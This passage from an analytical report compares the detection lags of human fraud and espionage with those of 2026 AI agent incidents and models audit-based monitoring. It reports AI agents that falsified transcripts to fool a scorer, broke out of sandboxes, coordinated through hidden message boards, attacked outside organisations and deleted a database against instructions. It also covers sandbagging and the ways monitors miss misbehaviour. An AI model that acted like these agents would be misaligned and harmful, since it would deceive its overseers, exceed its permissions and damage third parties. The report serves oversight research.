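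The effect looks strong, although the percentages imply only about seven employees in 17 healthcare cases. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for healthcare's heavy regulation and the possibility that its companies have fewer layers of management between staff and executives. Rewards could also attract false accusations. Weak lawsuits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere, but these were shareholders' lawsuits, not employees' complaints.

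Legal protection without a reward did less. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected whistleblowers from dismissal, yet the employees' share fell from 18% to 13% afterwards. The act also stopped managers from choosing their own auditors, and new standards gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%. Several reforms took effect around the time Arthur Andersen collapsed, so we can't tell which of these events made the difference.

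The study covers only frauds that became public, so it probably understates the role of boards and internal auditors, who may stop some frauds before the public learns of them.

### How the cases ended

The table lists the main cases from this and earlier sections. It leaves out Garbo because the Germans never found him out. Some triggers fit more than one category. Satyam's chairman, for instance, confessed because his company was about to run out of money.

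| Case | Start | First warning | Exposure | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff | 1970s to early 1990s (disputed) | May 2000 | December 2008 | Collapse: clients wanted their money |
| Satyam | 2003 or earlier | December 2008 | January 2009 | Confession |
| Wirecard | 2015 or earlier (alleged) | September 2016 | June 2020 | Routine check: auditor reached the banks |
| Tricolor | About 2018 (alleged) | Not publicly known | August 2025 | Data analysis: lenders questioned loan data |
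| BF Borgers | January 2021 or earlier | Not publicly known | May 2024 | Outside investigators: regulator |
| Hanssen | November 1979 | August 1990 | February 2001 | Defector: former Russian officer's file |
| Montes | December 1984 | 1996 | September 2001 | Outside investigators: FBI clues about an unnamed agent |
| Rocha | About 1981 | 2006 (press reports) | December 2023 | Outside investigators: undercover approach |
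| Cuba's double agents | 1978 | Not publicly known | June 1987 | Defector |
| Curveball | January 2000 | April 2002 | May 2004 | Outside investigators: employment record |
| Fujii | Early 1990s | April 2000 | June 2012 | Data analysis |
| Schön | 1998 | May 2002 | September 2002 | Data analysis: duplicated curves |
| Stapel | 2004 or earlier | August 2011 | September 2011 | Insider report |
| Dookhan | 2009 or earlier | 2010 | August 2012 | Insider report |
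| Woods | 2008 or earlier | July 2018 | November 2023 | Data analysis: intern's chance discovery |

Twelve of the 15 cases have a known first warning. In nine of them, it came more than a year and a half before exposure. Five of those nine had a gap of more than five years, and Montes had a gap of close to five. The other three cases were exposed within about four months of the first warning. Schön's and Stapel's accusers took their evidence to an institution that investigated promptly. At Satyam, the money ran out before anyone acted on the email.

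These cases are here because they are famous, so the table cannot show how common any trigger is or how often people ignore warnings. A fraud that a manager stops a week after the first complaint rarely becomes famous. Ignored warnings also help make a case notorious, and official inquiries then look for them.

The table also includes no warnings that turned out to be false. By 2009 the SEC was receiving hundreds of thousands of tips, complaints and referrals a year, and it could not have investigated each one thoroughly. Pursuing the wrong person can also do harm, as when the FBI suspected a CIA officer of Hanssen's spying. But a quick check can be justified even when a tip is probably false. If only one in 100 tips as detailed as Markopolos's had been correct, the SEC would have had to make about 100 requests to DTC to find a fraud worth billions.

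The evidence needed to expose the deception was often already available when the warning arrived, as with Wirecard, Fujii and Woods. Hanssen and Curveball were harder to expose because the decisive evidence was in Russian hands for Hanssen and in Iraq for Curveball.

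## How long hidden misbehaviour by AI systems has lasted

The FBI's case database recorded Robert Hanssen's searches for his own name for years before anyone read the logs. AI developers keep much more complete records of what their systems do, but in 2026 they too found serious misbehaviour in records they had held for months.

AI systems act as information intermediaries when they summarise documents, do research, write and review code, and report on their own work. A programmer who asks for a new feature may receive thousands of lines of code with a note that all the tests passed, and read only the note. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) apply ideas from personnel security, the field that tries to protect organisations from their own staff, to such systems. They define a human insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and suggest that the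 same definition works for an AI system.

### Deception, false reports and faults

A person who deceives either knows that a report is false or is indifferent to the risk that it is, but it is unclear whether an AI system can be in either state. Martin and Mercer argue that language models neither know nor care whether their output is true, and that apparent deceit may come from ambiguous instructions or patterns in the training data. Investigators can still distinguish between incidents by what the system did.

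Misbehaviour looks most intentional when a system falsifies a record and its own reasoning gives a purpose. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools) were working on a security test that many of them could not pass honestly. In its reasoning, one agent proposed creating a log with a "sanitized fake trajectory". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, for instance by making it look as if they had run a different command. The falsifications were small, and the agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the test's automated scorer, not human reviewers.

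Other false reports show no clear purpose. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database, despite his instructions to change nothing. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it. The report may have been just a bad guess, and it did not mislead him for long because he could test it himself.

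A fault can also go unnoticed without any false report. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but it scored well in other tests. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release, when users had complained publicly.

OpenAI's technical report on the events of July 2026 describes a deception but doesn't date it, so readers cannot calculate how long it went undetected. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and submitted the copy as its own work. The training system rewarded this, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found the case later, when it reviewed stored reasoning.

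### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented AI incident began in May 2026. OpenAI was training and testing agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep most of them off the internet and apart from each other. The agents could install software from an internal store called Artifactory. On 8 May an agent whose task required files from the web tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them. On 12 May another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. The next day other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and they came to use the store as a message board.

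By 26 May agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. The first warning came at about that time, when an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the message board or see its importance.

Staff had two more chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic made Artifactory crash, and the next day staff found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI closed the security holes it had found and rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new message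 board.

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some searched for clues on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

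According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. It connected them to the attack on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

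The lag was 69 days if counted from the note of 12 May to 20 July, with 14 days before the first warning and 55 after it. For the Hugging Face break-in alone, the lag was nine days at OpenAI and at most two or three at Hugging Face. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its staff had the right facts, but in separate places. The FBI had a similar problem when Hanssen's brother-in-law reported him to a supervisor who had no duty to pass the report on.

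### The German wiki

Meanwhile, some of OpenAI's agents were using a public website in the same way. According to a timeline by the software developer Willison, they began posting links on DSEWiki, a dormant German programming wiki, on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator noticed the posts and removed them as spam. From 16 June agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, many of them to share answers and ways to cheat. When they found that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

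The public learned of this on 4 September, 103 days after the first posts, when Reuters reported the findings of independent researchers. OpenAI confirmed the incident but did not say when it had learned of it, so the detection lag is unknown. The Rundown AI's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions* reports that the researchers recorded visits associated with OpenAI on 21 June, a day before most of the posting stopped. If those visits mark the discovery, the lag was 28 days, and OpenAI had another warning nearly three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The timing suggests that OpenAI had found the posts, but it does not establish what the visitors understood.

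Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated misalignment (an AI system departing from what people intended) mainly as a research question. It also said that standards for disclosing such incidents were overdue.

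Other cases probably remain undiscovered. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that soon after the Reuters story appeared, volunteers began finding more sites that agents had used.

### Claude's attacks on real organisations

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic, a competitor, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, the company had found three incidents in which versions of its model Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. In the tests, Claude was instructed to attack an invented company and told that it had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left internet access open, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests had noticed.

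The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so the lag was about three to four months. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. In another incident, Claude uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 computers had already run it. Anthropic's account gives no date for this upload, so its lag is unknown.

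The first search also missed an attack carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of test runs the search had overlooked, while collecting transcripts for outside investigators. The attack had gone unnoticed for between six and eight months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

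Each attack run involved only about 10 to 34 hours of work, so the misbehaviour had ended months before anyone found it. Human fraud usually continues until someone exposes it or the perpetrator retires. For AI, it helps to measure separately how long one episode stays hidden and how long people keep using a model without knowing that it tends to act this way.

### The September case and the known lags

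OpenAI detected the next escape much sooner. On 20 September 2026 one of its research models used a configuration error in its network's address-lookup service to get limited internet access. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), monitoring systems detected the unusual behaviour and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. The pause must have begun on the day of the escape. By then OpenAI had rebuilt its research systems in response to the Hugging Face attack and was watching for this kind of behaviour.

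| Incident | Began | Developer found out | Trigger | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message board and break-outs | 12 May 2026 | 20 July | Security alert | 69 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | Same alert | 9 days |
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | 24 May 2026 | Not published | Unknown | Cannot be computed |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three cases | April 2026 | 24 July | Another company's disclosure | 3–4 months |
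| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | Search of overlooked transcripts | 6–8 months |
| OpenAI research model | 20 September 2026 | 20 September | Monitoring | Less than a day |

These lags look short beside the 12-month median for workplace fraud, but they are severely right-truncated, because the table can include only incidents discovered by early December 2026. An incident from January 2026 could have a lag of at most about eleven months, and one that will take three years to come to light is not in the table yet. The rows are also few and not independent, since the Hugging Face break-in grew out of the message board and prompted Anthropic's search.

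Not every failure that a developer reports can go into such a table, either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. The company's earlier tests had not captured these failures, and it paused access to the model. Its summary does not date the first failure, so we cannot calculate how long the failures went undetected.

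### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers can measure detection more directly by training a model to have a hidden flaw and asking others to find it. In March 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published one such experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in AI training, even when the graders rewarded odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. They also trained it not to admit this aim.

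Four teams had three days to investigate the model without being told its hidden aim, and three of them found it. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies. Because only one team lacked the extra access, the experiment cannot show how much that access helped, but the training data was clearly useful because it contained documents describing the graders' preferences. A customer who uses an AI system over the internet has the same access as the fourth team.

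Anthropic later gave a similar task to AI agents. A single agent identified the planted aim in about 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations.

Planted flaws can be much harder to find when a model hides an ability than when it pursues an odd goal. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed badly on certain tests. A second team could not reliably tell these from models that were simply weak. Briefly training a model on a correct answer restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding something.

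All these auditors knew they were looking for a flaw. A developer usually has to suspect one first, and that can take much longer than the search. Anthropic started looking because something had gone wrong at another company. It found three real incidents in a day, but the earliest had by then gone unnoticed for at least 85 days, so timing only the search would have missed nearly all of the delay.

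An auditor who knows that a flaw is likely also has reason to take weak evidence more seriously. Suppose an audit flags 75% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. If half of all models are flawed, 88% of the flagged models have a flaw. If only one in 100 is flawed, 7% of the flagged models do. A developer who has seen many false alarms may then explain away the correct one, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June when they let the test continue.

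Real flaws may also appear only in situations that no auditor has thought to create. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal that Claude would attack real organisations. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution.

### How well the comparison with people holds

#### Records and replays

AI developers can store almost everything a model reads, writes and does. Such records let Anthropic discover in August an attack that had taken place in January. No such record exists of what Ana Montes memorised during her years at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the Colorado laboratory had deleted many of the files that could have established what Yvonne Woods did.

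The records are less complete than this suggests. Anthropic's first search left out a set of relevant transcripts, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and supplied two of the three outside investigators at OpenAI, noted gaps in the data that OpenAI first provided. The investigators also found falsified passages in 7% of transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive, which is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts they were given.

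A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it is not an independent check because the model produces it. In the PyPI case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this as a sincere mistake and considered all three incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's values, but it later withdrew that judgement. One of its newer monitors, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the case because it would have classed the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Network records of real internet addresses could have shown whether the environment was real without relying on the model's account. Written reasoning may also become less informative. Nolan reports that OpenAI, in tests of its Astra model, found a substantial decline in how much the reasoning could reveal about misbehaviour.

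Replaying the incident gave better evidence than reading Mythos 5's reasoning. Anthropic restarted the model from different points in the transcript and edited what it saw, which no investigator could do with a human suspect. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when those signs were unambiguous.

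#### Many copies of one model

Copies of an AI model have the same training, so a flaw in one is likely to be present in all of them, whereas catching one spy reveals little about whether other employees are honest. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board during the Hugging Face attack, and over 90% quickly joined in. A developer who understands why one agent joined can change or withdraw the model everywhere.

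But copies of a model can act differently. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped after it identified its target as real. In most of Anthropic's replays of that run, the model continued the attack, so the stop may have been luck. One good or bad run is therefore weak evidence about a model's usual behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one run in 1,000, someone who checks 100 runs has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Developers can do that many runs, provided they know which situation to test.

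Copies of Claude also share blind spots because they share training. If one copy misreads certain evidence as a sign of simulation, another copy reviewing the transcript might make the same mistake. In Anthropic's replays, separate copies did better when they saw each piece of evidence without the preceding context, which suggests that context caused some of the bias. A reviewer that sees different evidence is therefore a better check than another copy that reads the same account.

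#### Witnesses and defectors

Colleagues exposed Stapel and Dookhan, and investigators identified Hanssen from a Russian officer's file. An AI model working alone has no spouse, foreign handler or colleague who might expose it. If its misbehaviour also leaves no trace in its output or the records, it may go undetected.

OpenAI's agents acted as a group and left plenty of evidence in their 70,000 messages and files. Most of the agents that discovered the plan joined it instead of raising the alarm, even though they often recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Having more participants produced more evidence but did not lead to faster exposure. Similarly, the ACFE survey found that human frauds committed by groups went undetected for as long as those committed by individuals.

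Human witnesses still matter when a developer knows about a problem and keeps quiet. OpenAI employees spoke to Reuters about the wiki, and outside researchers had reconstructed the events from its public edit history. Official outside investigators have less freedom because they need the developer's permission. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days working on OpenAI's premises, mostly on the events of one week. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They said the report noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that such groups want to stay on good terms with the company so they can continue their work. Auditors whose clients can dismiss them have a similar problem.

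#### Vetting and replacement

Most known human insiders turn against their employers after joining, according to Martin and Mercer, so even an accurate background check can miss them. AI models can start misbehaving during training, before they are deployed. OpenAI's later review of stored reasoning showed that, during training, agents probed their surroundings more and more often, and severe forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also became more common. A check at that stage could have found the problem before the July tests, so vetting has more to find in a model than in most new employees.

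Developers also often replace models within months, which limits the harm from any one model but can hide how slow detection is. Suppose a certain flaw would take 12 months on average to detect, and models stay in use for 6 months on average. If detection and replacement happen at constant rates, developers would detect the flaw in only a third of the affected models, after an average of 4 months, and would replace the rest without ever detecting it.

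Replacing a model may not remove a flaw, because its successor is often trained on similar data with similar methods. Anthropic found the biased reasoning behind the PyPI incident in models going back to its Claude 4 series, although it had generally become less common. When a flaw passes from one version to the next, its duration should be counted across both versions.

#### Behaviour under test

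AI models, like experienced spies, can behave differently when they recognise a test. This makes replays of incidents harder to interpret, because a replay is itself a test. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. In every case, the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result does not show what they would do to a real organisation. A replay could also make a model seem safer than it is, if the model behaves well because it recognises that someone is checking.

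### Shorter or longer lags than with people

Shorter detection lags are most plausible for misbehaviour that leaves the sandbox. Developers can search automatically for the network traffic it creates, and one discovery can prompt them to search every stored transcript. Attacks also affect other organisations, which may notice them first, as Hugging Face did. The fall in the lag from 69 days in the spring and summer to less than a day in September is encouraging, but the September escape was a single case of a kind that OpenAI had just learned to look for.

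Faster detection does not necessarily mean less harm. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, and the agents went from running commands on one of its servers to controlling several server clusters in less than 13 hours. A human intruder would probably have needed much longer. Comparisons with people should therefore include what the system did before it was detected, as well as the number of days that passed.

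Deception could go undetected for longer when an AI system's reports look normal. A research summary that omits inconvenient studies, or a code review that approves a subtle flaw, creates no suspicious traffic. The reader may have asked for it because checking the original material would take too long. The same omission could appear in thousands of summaries, and a second copy of the model might approve all of them. If the model's reasoning gave a plausible explanation for the omission, complete logs would help only someone who compared the summary with its sources.

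All the detection lags in the table come from agents that accessed systems they should not have touched, and none from a misleading summary or review that people relied on for months. Such reports may be rare, but the lack of known cases is weak evidence of that, because developers have mostly looked for unauthorised access. Misleading reports may also be harder to notice, much as a false expense claim is harder to notice than cash missing from a till.

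## Designing AI monitoring around the expected lag

A misleading summary creates no suspicious network traffic, so usually the only way to catch one is to compare it with its sources. Checking every summary would take too long, but an organisation can check a random sample, and the size of the sample largely determines how long a deception goes undetected.

### From audit rate to detection lag

Suppose an AI system produces *a* outputs a day, of which a share *s* are deceptive. Auditors check a random fraction *r* of all outputs, and when they check a deceptive one they recognise it with probability *d*. The detection rate per day is

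a × s × r × d,

and the mean lag is 1 divided by that rate. Take a system that writes 10,000 summaries a day, one of them deceptive. Auditors check 1% of the summaries and recognise half of the deceptive ones they see. The detection rate is 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 a day, which gives a mean lag of 200 days. The median is 139 days, and one such deception in twenty would last more than 599 days.

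The expected number of deceptive summaries up to and including the first one detected is 1/(r × d), which is also 200 here. This number does not depend on *a* or *s*. If the system worked ten times as fast, auditors checking the same 1% would catch it after 20 days on average, but it would still have produced 200 deceptive summaries by then. A short lag in days can therefore make a fast system look safer than it is. To reduce the count, the organisation has to audit a larger share of the outputs or get better at recognising deception.

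A fast system can do most of its damage after the first warning if it keeps running while staff decide what to do. Over *w* days, it produces a × s × w more deceptive outputs. A delay of 55 days, like OpenAI's in 2026, would add 55 deceptive summaries in the example, or 5,500 if the system were 100 times as fast.

The formula also assumes that every deceptive output is equally likely to be sampled and equally important. In Sobel's model of credibility, an enemy saves the lie for the decision that matters most. Under the same random audits, a system that deceived once a year would go undetected for 200 years on average. The remedy is to audit important outputs more often. If 100 of the 10,000 daily summaries matter much more than the rest, checking all 100 takes no more work than the random sample did, and auditors would detect the deception, on average, by the second deceptive summary among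 them. The other 9,900 would then go unchecked, so some of the audits should stay random.

### What a clean record proves

If auditors have checked *n* outputs and found no deception, the 95% upper bound on the share of deceptive outputs is about 3/(n × d). The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the auditors in the example have found nothing after 200 days and 20,000 summaries, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so they cannot rule out that the system is producing three deceptive summaries every day. Lowering the bound to one a day would take 60,000 clean audits, or 600 days.

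The bound is only as accurate as the estimate of *d*. Managers can estimate *d* by planting deceptive summaries among those the auditors check. If the auditors find 10 out of 20, the true value of *d* is probably between 27% and 73%. If it is 27%, the bound after 20,000 audits rises to 5.5 in 10,000. Planted examples may also be easier to recognise than real ones, because staff can plant only the kinds of deception they have thought of.

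OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents shows how much the meaning of a clean record depends on *d*. IT Brief UK reports that tens of millions of sessions produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the top level. If the monitor recognised just 10% of serious misbehaviour, a clean record over 20 million sessions would mean that fewer than two sessions in a million contained any. But OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed misbehaviour in real work, so the 10% is a guess, and a lower figure would make the result less reassuring.

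### When the monitor cannot recognise the deception

A monitor may be unable to recognise a certain kind of deception at all, for instance because it treats the explanation in the model's written reasoning as true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the monitor is blind in this way. Suppose also that deception is present and the monitor has found nothing, after enough audits that a capable monitor would have found it 95% of the time. Before the audits, the probability that the monitor was capable but would miss the deception by chance was 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the probability that it was blind was 0.1. Given that it found nothing, the probability that it is blind is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.045), or about 69%.

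A developer usually does not know whether deception is present. If the chance of deception was 20% before the audits, finding nothing lowers it to 3.5%. More audits with the same monitor cannot lower it below 2.4%, because a blind monitor finds nothing however long it runs. A second copy of that monitor does not change this floor, but a second monitor with an independent 10% chance of blindness lowers it to about 0.25%.

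A safeguard can also raise no alarms because part of it is not working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's account of February to July, disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automated filters for dangerous requests. According to a 2026 commentary with the same title, the company had not noticed the gap earlier and revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. Sending known dangerous requests through every route to the model each day might have revealed the gap much sooner.

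### False alarms

Suppose an automated monitor reads all 10,000 summaries each day and flags 90% of deceptive ones and 1% of honest ones. If one summary a day is deceptive, the monitor flags about 101, fewer than 1% of which are deceptive. If a person needs 20 minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes about 34 hours a day. That would occupy more than four full-time reviewers, who would almost always find nothing wrong.

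The monitor is still useful. The same number of random audits would include a deceptive summary about once in 100 days, while the flagged summaries include one on most days. If reviewers recognise half of the deceptive summaries they check, the monitor cuts the mean lag from 200 days to just over two. Even if so many false alarms made reviewers careless and they recognised only a tenth, the mean lag would be 11 days. But these figures apply only to deception that the monitor can detect. For any other kind, the lag depends only on the remaining random audits, so an organisation that moved all its reviewers to checking flags would have no way of finding it.

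A second automated stage can reduce the reviewers' workload. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, reviewers get about six flags a day, and one in seven is correct. However, the two stages together catch 81% of deceptive summaries, compared with 90% for the first stage alone. The second stage also can't catch deceptive summaries that the first stage missed, because it sees only what the first stage flagged.

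### Audits the system cannot prepare for

Among organisations that suffered workplace fraud, those that used surprise audits had half the median detection lag of those that did not, though the audits probably explain only part of the gap. Ana Montes knew that guards searched bags, so she memorised documents instead of carrying them out. An AI system may likewise behave well when it recognises a test. Auditors can avoid this by sampling work that the system has already delivered and can no longer change.

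The system should also not influence which work the auditors choose. Yvonne Woods's colleagues could steer their cases towards friendly reviewers, and a coding agent that decides which of its changes need human review has a similar opportunity. The main drawback of auditing is the labour it takes. At 20 minutes each, the 100 daily audits in the example take 33 hours, which uses up some of the time the AI system saved. The main objection is that an audit of delivered work comes too late to stop the harm from that output.

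An audit should also be independent of the system being audited, unlike the checks that reassured Wirecard's auditors and the SEC. To audit a research summary, the auditor should find the original studies rather than rely on the system's quotations. To audit a coding agent, the auditor should run the tests on a machine that the agent cannot alter.

Even an audit that uses independent evidence can miss most deception if it checks whether a result is correct rather than whether the work was done. In the earlier example of Annie Dookhan's drug samples, retesting would catch only the 5% of invented results that were wrong, so *d* would be 5%. Similarly, if an agent says that it ran tests when it did not, and its code is usually sound, rerunning the tests would miss most of the false claims. A protected log of which programs ran would expose nearly all of them. With 1% of outputs audited, using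 the log would reduce the expected number of false claims up to the first detection from 2,000 (at *d* = 5%) to about 100.

Collecting such evidence can take more work than producing the output did, and sometimes none exists, as with Garbo's prediction of a second landing in France. Auditors of AI forecasts and recommendations may have to settle for asking someone else to work through the same material without seeing the system's answer.

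Agreement between two copies of an AI model that review the same transcript may be no better evidence than agreement among the CIA's Cuban agents was. A developer should therefore give the second monitor different evidence and build it from a different model. The extra monitor needs computing power and adds its own false alarms. A harder problem is establishing how different two monitors are. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so the chance that both miss a deception could be well above the 1% in the example.

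### Getting someone to act on a warning

Hanssen's brother-in-law told a supervisor who had no duty to pass the report on, and a union official warned Dookhan's colleague against defaming her. An AI developer can avoid both problems by having one office outside the project concerned. That office must record every report and protect the person who made it. It should also take reports from outsiders. The moderator who deleted agents' posts from the German wiki as spam had useful evidence but no obvious person to send it to.

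Staff have to read many mistaken reports, some of which will harm innocent colleagues. Protecting whistleblowers from dismissal may also not be enough by itself. In research by Dyck and colleagues, large rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward more than this protection did.

A warning that reaches the right office can still go unaddressed for years, as the warnings about Fujii and Wirecard did. A deadline for investigating it helps most if the AI system stops running when nobody has disproved the warning in time, since otherwise the people in charge lose nothing by delaying.

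Pausing for false alarms is expensive. If a pause costs $50,000 and one warning in 100 is correct, pausing is worthwhile only if it prevents at least $5 million of harm when the warning is correct. The organisation can calculate this threshold in advance and reserve automatic pauses for warnings about serious harm.

The main objection to deadlines is that people will meet them with a superficial check, as Woods's technical manager did. Requiring anyone who closes a warning to name the independent check they made and its result would make this harder. SEC staff could not have closed the Madoff inquiries under such a rule, because they never obtained records directly from the depository.

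### Keeping records and rechecking old work

The Defense Intelligence Agency kept its polygraph charts for 90 days, so nobody could re-examine Montes's when doubts arose. In the example, an organisation that deleted its logs after 200 days would have no record of the beginning of more than a third of the deceptions it found. Keeping them for 600 days would reduce that to one in twenty. Observed lags are usually shorter than true lags because of right truncation, so it would be sensible to keep the logs even longer.

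Storing text is fairly cheap, but detailed records of a model's internal activity cost more. Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping logs than cost, because the logs may contain customers' medical questions or unpublished accounts, and someone could steal them. A developer could keep complete logs of its own training and testing for years, and let customers choose between shorter storage and longer storage that gives a better chance of finding out what went wrong.

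After a deception is exposed, someone also has to recheck old work, as reviewers did with Fujii's papers and Dookhan's samples. An AI system that produced 10,000 summaries a day for 200 days would leave 2 million to recheck, about 200 of them deceptive. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 670,000 hours, so another AI system would have to do most of it, and that system might miss what the original monitor missed. People could check the summaries behind the most important decisions themselves.

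Old records are also useful for testing new monitors. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its model for long tasks had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Such a test gives an estimate of *d* for failures the developer knows about, but *d* may be much lower for other failures.

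### Limiting the harm possible within one lag

Madoff's fraud grew many times larger after Markopolos's first warning, and nothing limited how much money clients could entrust to Madoff while his claims went unchecked. An organisation can limit how much it entrusts to an AI system based on how long it expects deception to go undetected.

Suppose an AI agent may approve refunds of up to $500, and auditors check 1% of the approvals and recognise half of the fraudulent ones they check. They catch one fraudulent refund in 200 on average, so the expected loss up to the first detection is at most 200 × $500 = $100,000. There is a 5% chance that the agent will approve more than about 600 fraudulent refunds before one is detected, and 600 refunds could cost up to $300,000. If the company can afford to lose only $30,000 in that case, it can lower the limit to $50 or make the audits ten times as effective.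 It also has to allow for refunds approved while staff respond to a warning.

A lower limit means people must approve more refunds, and managers will want to raise it after a few quiet months. The number of clean audits and the auditors' success at detecting planted cases are better grounds for raising it than the time that has passed. Even if both are high, a deceiver might have been waiting until it could handle larger amounts.

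The more serious objection is that a single output can cause some harms. The Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database with one command. Auditing 1% of such commands afterwards would be nearly useless, however short the detection lag, so someone independent of the agent has to approve each one before it runs.

### What AI companies were doing in late 2026

OpenAI changed its monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. For the most serious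 alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This reverses the approach of June, when staff let a test continue after an alert. OpenAI requires the monitoring for both reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, it covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total computing this covers.

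OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) lists four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer selects what the later ones examine, so the later layers mainly reduce false alarms and may never receive misbehaviour that the first one misses. OpenAI also tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic. The audits are the part of the system best placed to find what the first layer misses.

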